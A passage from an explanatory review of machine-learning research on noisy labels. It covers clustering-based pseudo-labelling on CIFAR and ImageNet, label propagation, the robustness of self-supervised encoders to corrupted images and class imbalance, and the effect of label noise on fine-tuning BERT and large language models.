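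The table also includes SPICE and ProPos, two clustering methods that use contrastive learning. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and ImageNet-Dogs has 15 dog breeds. The ± figures show the spread across runs, where the papers report it.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | ImageNet-Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on SimCLR features | 65.9% ± 5.7 | 39.5% ± 1.9 | not reported |
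| SCAN | 87.6% ± 0.4 | 45.9% ± 2.7 | 44.6% |
| ASD with FreeMatch | 93.1% ± 1.8 | 43.2% ± 4.0 | 65.9% ± 2.5 |
| SPICE, ResNet-34 | 92.6% | 53.8% | 67.5% |
| ProPos, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 52.8% | 47.4% |
| ProPos, ResNet-34 | 94.3% | 61.4% | 74.5% |

Accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-20 and the dog breeds. It also depends heavily on the network, since ProPos gained 27 points on the dog breeds with a deeper network. CIFAR-20 is difficult partly because its groups are somewhat arbitrary, and a clustering method cannot infer from images alone how the dataset's creators chose to group animals.

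*You Can Trust Your Clustering Model* (2025) uses five common clustering benchmarks, none with more than 20 classes. Accuracy can fall quickly as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet, Van Gansbeke and colleagues reported 76.8% for 50 classes, 58.1% for 200 and 39.9% for all 1,000 in 2020. By comparison, a SimCLR network fine-tuned on 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 images per class, reached 48.3%.

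A few correct labels can do better than clusters on CIFAR-10 too. With 40 correct labels, four per class, FreeMatch reached 95.1%. With the same semi-supervised method and type of network but no correct labels, ASD reached 93.5%. Someone with a very noisy dataset might therefore do better to check 40 labels than to discard all the labels.

### Small clusters and one-sided errors

Voting on a cluster's label is unreliable when the cluster has too few images. Suppose a cluster has 20 images, all of cats, and 80% of the labels are wrong. On average, "cat" gets four votes and each of the nine other classes gets 1.8, but chance can easily reverse a lead of about two votes. With ties settled at random, the vote picks a wrong class about 52% of the time.

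That is still fewer wrong labels than the original 80%, but the vote has replaced scattered errors, which a network could average out, with grouped ones much like those human annotators make. All 20 cats in a cluster where the wrong label wins the vote now carry that label.

Larger clusters make the vote less sensitive to individual wrong labels, but they usually mix more classes. Shrinking a cluster to one image guarantees that it contains only one class, but the vote is then just that image's original label. When Van Gansbeke and colleagues divided CIFAR-20 into 40 clusters instead of 20 and let several clusters share a class, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 55.1%. They warn that the two scores are not strictly comparable, because letting clusters share a class makes it easier to match clusters to classes.

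A larger cluster does not make the majority vote correct if the errors mostly go to one class and that wrong label is more common than the right one. If 60% of the 4,400 cats in the earlier example are labelled "dog", "dog" gets at least 2,640 votes and "cat" about 1,760. The vote then labels all 5,000 images "dog", and the share of cats labelled correctly falls from 40% to zero.

Impure clusters can fail even below the usual 50% limit. If the other 12% of the cluster are correctly labelled dogs and η is the noise rate among the cats, "cat" gets 0.88(1 − η) of the labels and "dog" gets 0.12 + 0.88η. These shares are equal when η is 43%. Clustering algorithms and human annotators are both likely to confuse cats with dogs, so their mistakes can reinforce each other.

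### Label propagation

Label propagation holds a local vote around each image instead of one vote per cluster. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Semi-supervised Learning for Data Labeling and Quality Evaluation*, applied it to CIFAR as follows:

1. Train an encoder with BYOL and compute every image's features.
2. Link each image to its nearest neighbours, ten on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, with stronger links to more similar images.
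3. Replace each image's label with a weighted mix of its neighbours' labels.
4. Repeat step 3 for 20 rounds. If a person has checked some of the labels, restore those after each round.

If W holds the scaled link strengths and Y has one row of label weights per image, each round computes Y ← W·Y. In the first round, an image receives label weights only from its direct neighbours. In the second, it also receives the weights they got from their own neighbours, so more images influence its label with every round. If the features are good, few links connect different classes, which limits the spread of labels from one class to another.

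Bai and colleagues added random errors to the labels and measured how many remained after each round of propagation. Propagation quickly reduced the noise at rates below 80%, but increased it at 90%. They attribute the increase to neighbours no longer tending to share a label when so many labels are wrong. If every replacement label is wrong, 90% is also the flipping threshold for ten classes, where the correct label is no more common than any other, so propagation couldn't recover the correct labels even if every link joined two examples of the same class.

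With half the labels wrong, the method reached 97.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on CIFAR-100. A vote among neighbours with clean labels reached 98.5% and 89.6%, so heavy noise lowered accuracy by only 1.1 and 4.1 percentage points. However, the features were unusually good because the encoder, a Vision Transformer, started from the downloaded weights of BEiT, another pretrained network. These results therefore provide little evidence of what can be achieved with CIFAR images alone.

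### Cluster errors as label noise

Training on cluster labels means training on noisy labels, because every image in the wrong cluster gets the wrong label. The noise rate is one minus the clustering accuracy, which is about 6% for the best CIFAR-10 methods and 60% for SCAN on all of ImageNet. On ImageNet, Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that misplaced images were mostly in clusters for related classes, such as another breed of dog. Because these errors depend on image features rather than chance, a network trained on them can learn them as a general rule.

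Random errors in pseudo-labels do much less damage. Li's method, PEC-CDC, trains one small network per cluster to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on that cluster's images. A large copying error suggests that an image does not belong in the cluster, and the method leaves it out of the next round of training. When Li replaced 40% of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 with random wrong ones, accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 91.1%. An older version without the copying networks lost about one percentage point. Both results come from a single run of ten epochs.

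Adding more pseudo-labels doesn't necessarily help. Duan and colleagues trained FixMatch, a semi-supervised method, on different numbers of CIFAR-10 labels with the same share of errors, and found that accuracy fell as the number of labels grew. This seems to contradict Rolnick and colleagues' finding that a larger noisy dataset can make up for its errors. A likely reason is that FixMatch already learns from every image without its label, so extra labels add wrong answers to memorise but no new images.

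For this reason, ASD uses only 40 pseudo-labelled images at a time on CIFAR-10. Too small a sample would miss whole classes, but 40 random images include all ten classes about 86% of the time, according to Duan and colleagues' formula. ASD draws a new sample at every training step so that classes missing from one sample can appear in later ones.

Mahon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Selective Pseudo-Label Clustering*, train only on pseudo-labels that several clusterings agree on:

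1. Train several autoencoders, which compress images and rebuild them, from different random starts.
2. Cluster the images separately in each one's features, and match up the cluster numbers.
3. Where all the clusterings agree on an image, train on its cluster number. Otherwise, train only on rebuilding the image.
4. Repeat until the number of agreed images stops growing.

The clusterings will probably disagree about a handwritten 3 that looks like a 5, so its pseudo-label does no harm. Mahon and Lukasiewicz prove that agreement makes a pseudo-label more likely to be right, provided that each clustering adds some information the others lack. If all of them put the same odd-looking 3 among the 5s, checking for agreement will not catch the mistake.

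Methods for human label noise can make clusters worse when used to clean them up. Park, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Unsupervised Image Clustering With Robust Learning*, applied DivideMix, two other noise-handling methods and their own method, RUC, to SCAN's cluster labels. The table shows final accuracy.

| Method applied to SCAN's labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
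| None | 88.7% | 50.6% | 81.4% |
| DivideMix | 86.5% | 53.5% | 80.6% |
| M-correction | 81.6% | 48.5% | 81.1% |
| P-correction | 87.7% | 49.5% | 81.2% |
| RUC | 90.1% | 54.3% | 86.6% |

Incorrect cluster labels fit the features that the network is learning, so they may not have the high loss that DivideMix uses to identify incorrect labels. This would explain why DivideMix lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets.

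RUC starts by looking for evidence beyond the loss:

1. Trust a cluster label if SCAN gave it a probability above 0.99 and it matches the vote of the image's 100 nearest neighbours in separately learned features.
2. Train two networks with MixMatch, treating all other images as unlabelled. Each network helps to correct the labels that the other learns from.
3. Soften the trusted labels by giving some probability to the other classes, so that the networks do not become too sure of a mistake.
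4. After each epoch, add images on which at least one network has become confident.

Choosing which labels to trust by confidence alone gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as using both tests (90.3% and 90.1%). This is despite SCAN often assigning almost full confidence to wrong labels, which should make confidence alone a weak test. RUC improved on SCAN only slightly where SCAN was already accurate, and more on STL-10, a set of 13,000 photographs.

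### Using clusters and noisy labels together

Sachdeva and colleagues' ScanMix combines clusters with labels, because labels are most useful when fairly clean and clusters when the labels are very noisy. It pretrains with SimCLR, finds each image's neighbours and then runs DivideMix. During training, it also trains the network to make the same prediction for neighbours that the network already places in the same class.

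| Noise | DivideMix | SCAN, then DivideMix | ScanMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 94.6% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% symmetric | 76.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 49% class-dependent | 83.7% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 31.5% | 52.8% | 58.5% |

At 90% noise on CIFAR-10, clustering during training added nothing to the gain from starting with SCAN. It did help on CIFAR-100 and under class-dependent noise just below the flipping threshold, where the neighbours may have helped separate classes that the labels barely distinguished.

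ScanMix also did better than DivideMix under instance-dependent noise generated by other networks. With 32% to 38% of the labels wrong, the gain was four to five points on CIFAR-10, but about one point or less on CIFAR-100. On the real label errors of Clothing-1M, ScanMix scored 74.4% and DivideMix 74.8%, although ScanMix did not use ImageNet weights. Training on CIFAR-10 took 28 GPU hours with ScanMix and 14 with DivideMix.

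Sun, Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction Consistency Regularization for Learning with Noise Labels Based on Contrastive Clustering*, use clusters to influence a classifier without replacing any labels. They divide the images into more clusters than there are classes, and name each cluster after the class that the classifier most often predicts for its members. An extra loss term penalises predictions that differ from those typical of the cluster. The names also influence the clustering, but only through images on which the classifier is confident. If the classifier has already learned wrong labels for a group of images in a cluster, it can misname the cluster and spread the error to the remaining members.

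## Corrupted inputs and mislabelled text

Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot harm it, but blurred, foggy or grainy images can. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) corrupted CIFAR-10 images in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* and found that SimCLR, a self-supervised method, lost accuracy faster than supervised training with correct labels. Language models provide another test of label-free pretraining, because they learn from unlabelled text before they are fine-tuned on labels.

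### SimCLR and supervised training on corrupted images

Van Assel and colleagues gave every image a fixed corruption, such as fog, frost or blur, at one of five severities. They trained one ResNet-50 on the correct labels and pretrained another with SimCLR, using the same augmentations (random changes such as crops, flips and colour shifts) for both. They froze the SimCLR encoder and trained a linear head on the labels. As fog or frost became more severe, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to about 40%.

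A network learns from labels which differences between images to ignore. If a cat in thick fog and a cat in thin fog have the same label, it learns to ignore the fog. SimCLR uses no labels, so it can learn this only from its augmentations. Two crops of a foggy photograph share much of the same fog, so the encoder can use the fog to match them.

Training on the labels could also change all of the supervised network's weights, but only the head of the SimCLR network. Fine-tuning the SimCLR encoder might have narrowed the gap.

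### How augmentations determine what an encoder keeps

Van Assel and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models. In their setting, some directions in the data contain useful information, others contain only noise, and the encoder has room for just the useful ones. The augmentations add random variation to every direction and can also add a fresh copy of the noise, scaled by a factor α.

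With enough examples, supervised training learns to ignore the noise regardless of the augmentations, because the noise is unrelated to the labels. Self-supervised training ignores it only if α² is above a certain threshold, no matter how much data there is.

The threshold comes from each direction's score. Let s be a direction's variance in the data and t the variance that the augmentations add to it. Joint-embedding methods such as SimCLR and DINO compare the features of different views and in effect score each direction by s/(s + t), the share of the variance that two views of an image have in common. Reconstruction methods such as MAE score it by s/√(s + t). In both cases, the encoder keeps the directions with the highest scores.

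Suppose the data have one useful direction with variance 4 and one noise direction with variance 9. Suppose also that the encoder can keep only one of these directions, and that ordinary augmentations add a variance of 1 to each.

| Method | Score of useful direction | Score of noise, ordinary augmentations | Score of noise, α² = 0.25 | α² needed to drop the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-embedding | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | above 0.14 |
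| Reconstruction | 1.79 | 2.85 | 2.57 | above 1.70 |

With ordinary augmentations, both joint embedding and reconstruction keep the noise and discard the useful direction. Adding a little noise corrects this for joint embedding, but reconstruction needs about 12 times as much added variance. When the noise has less variance than the useful direction, reconstruction needs less added variance than joint embedding, because its score favours directions with large variance.

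Experiments on 100 ImageNet classes fit the prediction for strong noise. The table shows the accuracy of a linear head at the lowest and highest severity.

| Corruption | BYOL | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 66.7% → 58.7% | 68.7% → 60.2% | 64.9% → 46.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.2% → 56.4% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 61.6% → 44.8% |
| Zoom blur | 70.1% → 63.8% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 64.1% → 51.3% |

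MAE lost the most accuracy under every corruption. Reconstruction methods often need fine-tuning to do well, though, and these encoders were frozen.

If the type of corruption is known, adding it to the augmentations can help a lot. With fog at the fourth severity level, this raised SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.0% to 67.1%. At the highest severity, it raised the accuracy of VICReg, a method related to Barlow Twins, from 43.5% to 70.9%. The added fog did not have to be as strong or as weak as the fog in the images.

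The change improved SimCLR in 54 of 80 cases, spanning 16 types of corruption at five severities each. It did not help with spatter, which can cover part of the object. The theory assumes that noise and useful information lie in separate directions, so it does not apply when the corruption hides the object.

### Training DINOv2 on noisy images

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, measured how much noisy images harm DINOv2 and whether longer training helps. They added Gaussian noise to 50,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes and trained the encoder from random weights. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. At σ = 255, a person cannot recognise many of the images.

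Some of the networks trained on denoised images first, then on the noisy ones. The table gives the accuracy of linear heads on test images with the same noise as the training images.

| Training images | 200 epochs | 500 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.1% | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| σ = 50 | 65.0% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| σ = 50, denoised first | 72.8% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| σ = 100 | 55.4% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
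| σ = 100, denoised first | 68.1% | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| σ = 255 | 35.8% | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| σ = 255, denoised first | 47.9% | 54.7% | 59.0% |

At σ = 100, training only on noisy images lowered accuracy by 18.7 points after 200 epochs and by 9.8 after 1,000. Longer training therefore reversed part of the damage, whereas with wrong labels it usually leads the network to memorise the errors. More data seems to help too. On the full ImageNet training set of about 1.3 million images, the same noise lowered accuracy by 8.3 points after only 100 epochs, although that experiment also used a larger network.

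Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the test images are noisy, because the noise hides part of the picture. But training on noisy images also produced worse features. After 1,000 epochs at σ = 100, the network trained only on noisy images scored 74.6% on clean test images, 6.8 points below the network trained on clean images.

The schedule from denoised to noisy images needs no clean images:

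1. Train a denoiser on the noisy images alone. It samples two smaller images from each noisy one and learns to predict one from the other. Random noise differs between the two, so the denoiser can predict only what they share.
2. Train DINOv2 on the denoised images, for 140 of the 200 epochs in the shortest schedule.
3. Restart the learning-rate schedule and train on the original noisy images for the remaining 60 epochs.

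Once trained, the encoder can be used without the denoiser. At σ = 100, it scored within a point of a system that denoised every image before classifying it. Starting training with denoised images helped nearly twice as much as restarting the schedule, and doing both helped more than the sum of the separate gains.

At σ = 255, Lu and colleagues also penalised the encoder for drifting from a frozen copy that received the denoised images. This raised accuracy after 200 epochs from 47.9% to 54.6%. The schedule helped other pretraining methods too, but only by about two points for SimCLR and one for SimSiam at σ = 100.

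### Uneven class sizes

Learning without labels can be an advantage when some classes are rare. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) compared features learned by supervised training and by MoCo v2 on balanced and uneven sets of ImageNet images. In the uneven sets, the most common class had 250 times as many images as the rarest. To test the features alone, they trained linear heads on the full, balanced ImageNet training set.

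Averaged over five dataset sizes, from 14,000 to 116,000 images, uneven classes lowered the accuracy of the supervised features by 2.0 points and that of the MoCo features by 0.7. The team also fine-tuned both kinds of encoder on photographs of birds, cars, aircraft and pets. Training on uneven classes lowered accuracy on these photographs by an average of 1.4 points for the supervised encoders, but did not lower the average for the MoCo encoders. These differences are small, and the supervised features were still more accurate on ImageNet itself at every dataset size except the smallest.

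The advantage also appeared when the final classifier had to learn from labels spread unevenly across classes. On a version of ImageNet with this imbalance, MoCo pretraining followed by fine-tuning reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for a network that learned its features from the labels. Both networks' heads were retrained with rare classes sampled more often. The MoCo network also had stronger augmentations during fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gap.

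Liu and colleagues argue that supervised training mainly learns features that separate the common classes, while self-supervised training also learns other features that may help with rare ones. They tested this with CIFAR-10 images made of two halves. Five common classes had 5,000 images each, with the labelled object on the left and a random half-image on the right. Five rare classes had ten images each, with a blank left half and the object on the right.

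In images of the common classes, the right half is unrelated to the label but contains features that would help to recognise the rare classes. When a head was trained on plenty of rare-class images, accuracy on those classes was 70.1% with SimCLR features and 44.3% with supervised features. The images were designed to exaggerate the effect, so these results don't show how large the gap would be on ordinary datasets.

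The corruption experiments show the drawback of an encoder that keeps information the labels do not require. That information may be a useful feature of a rare class, or it may be image corruption such as fog.

### BERT with random errors and labelling rules

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words in ordinary text. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, fine-tuned it on noisy labels and compared random errors with errors from labelling rules. They tested random errors on AG-News, which has 108,000 training articles in four classes, and rule-based errors on small sets of news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá. One rule uses a list of African countries and capitals to label headlines as "Africa".

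They used accuracy on held-out examples with noisy labels to decide when to stop training. The table compares this with training until the loss levelled off.

| Training set and errors | Noise rate | Clean labels | Noisy labels, early stopping | Noisy labels, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, symmetric | 40% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| AG-News, symmetric | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
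| Yorùbá, labelling rules | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa, labelling rules | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

With early stopping, BERT lost only nine points on AG-News when 70% of the labels were wrong, close to the 75% flipping threshold for four classes. Early stopping saved 42 points on AG-News but none on Hausa. Errors made by a labelling rule depend on the words in the headline, so BERT can learn them as a general pattern while it learns the correct labels. Correct and wrong labels were also much harder to tell apart by their losses on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines than on AG-News.

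Two other differences make the Hausa result worse. AG-News has more than 50 times as many training examples, and wrong labels outnumbered correct ones for the Hausa class "Nigeria". The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of labelling rules from the effects of a small dataset and a mostly mislabelled class.

Noise-handling methods did little for Hausa. Co-teaching lowered accuracy to 31.7%, and a method given the true transition matrix scored 46.6%. When 45% of each AG-News class was mislabelled as one other class, using the true matrix raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9%.

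Zhu and colleagues did not train a network without pretraining, so their results cannot show how much pretraining contributed. In an experiment on multiple-choice decisions, Khan and Misri compared a pretrained model that uses ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, with a simple classifier that had no pretraining. The pretrained model was only one point more accurate with clean labels, but almost 12 points more accurate with 40% symmetric noise (78.1% versus 66.4%).

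When 20% of the labels were wrong and gave an easily confused option, the simple classifier lost 10.1 points, about a third more than the pretrained model. The pretrained model's advantage was proportionally smaller than under symmetric noise. It already answered 69.4% of the questions correctly before this fine-tuning, so its robustness may not come only from learning without labels.

Label noise also changed the model's confidence. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 24.3 points below with 40% symmetric noise. Training on wrong labels makes a model spread its probabilities over more options, and the training program had also adjusted the confidence scores using noisy labels. A system that passes low-confidence cases to a person would therefore pass on many more cases.

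### Large language models and wrong answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports experiments with GPT-2, Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) and Llama-2 (7 billion weights), all far behind the best models of 2026. The tasks included classifying reviews as positive or negative and finding the answer to a question in a passage. The label noise reversed the review labels or replaced the correct answers with answers to other questions. Separate runs added typing errors to about 10% of the words in the affected inputs.

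The review scores below are accuracies. The question-answering scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model and task | Clean data | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | Typing errors in 40% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reviews | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2, reviews | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2, reviews | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
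| Qwen2, questions | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2, questions | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |

Label-free pretraining did not protect Qwen2 from heavy noise in the review labels. When 40% of the labels were wrong, its accuracy was close to 60%, the share of labels that were correct. Llama-2's accuracy fell by nine points at the same noise rate.

Some results are erratic. Llama-2 scored higher on reviews with 30% of the labels wrong than with none, and its question-answering score fell sharply at 30% and then recovered at 40%. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable. But wrong labels and answers clearly did more damage than typing errors, partly because a wrong label replaces the whole answer, while typing errors leave most of the input readable.

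The third task was translation from English to French. Replacing 40% of the French translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's score only from 52.0 to 50.4 on a standard 100-point scale. Unrelated sentences have little in common, so their effects may mostly cancel, although the wrong answers in the question-answering task were also random and did much more harm.

Updating only a small set of added weights did not make GPT-2 more robust. With 40% of the review labels wrong, it reached 73.9% this way and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. Across the three models, noise changed the early layers little and mostly affected later layers, which hold more information about the task. Much of the pretrained network may therefore change little during fine-tuning on wrong labels, even when the model's answers get worse.

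A wrong final answer does not make a whole training example useless. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions to reasoning problems, all with wrong final answers, could improve a weaker model more than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to differences in the distribution of the text. Many of the intermediate steps may also be correct, whereas a wrong class label has no correct part to learn from.

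### Errors in pretraining labels and captions

Wrong labels can affect an encoder if its pretraining uses labels or captions, as it did for CLIP and for the many downloaded encoders trained on ImageNet's labels. If similar objects are regularly mislabelled in the labels or captions, the encoder may learn to confuse them, and every later task would start from the features it learned.

Pretraining on data with such errors can still produce useful features. In the CIFAR experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, pretraining on labelled ImageNet images greatly reduced the damage from label noise, even though ImageNet's labels are imperfect. Those experiments did not vary the number of errors in the pretraining labels, so they cannot show how much better the features would have been with cleaner labels.

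When a language model is trained to predict the next word, the text provides both the input and the target. This kind of pretraining needs no human labels, but a misprint is still a wrong target when the model has to predict it and a corrupted input when the model predicts the words that follow.
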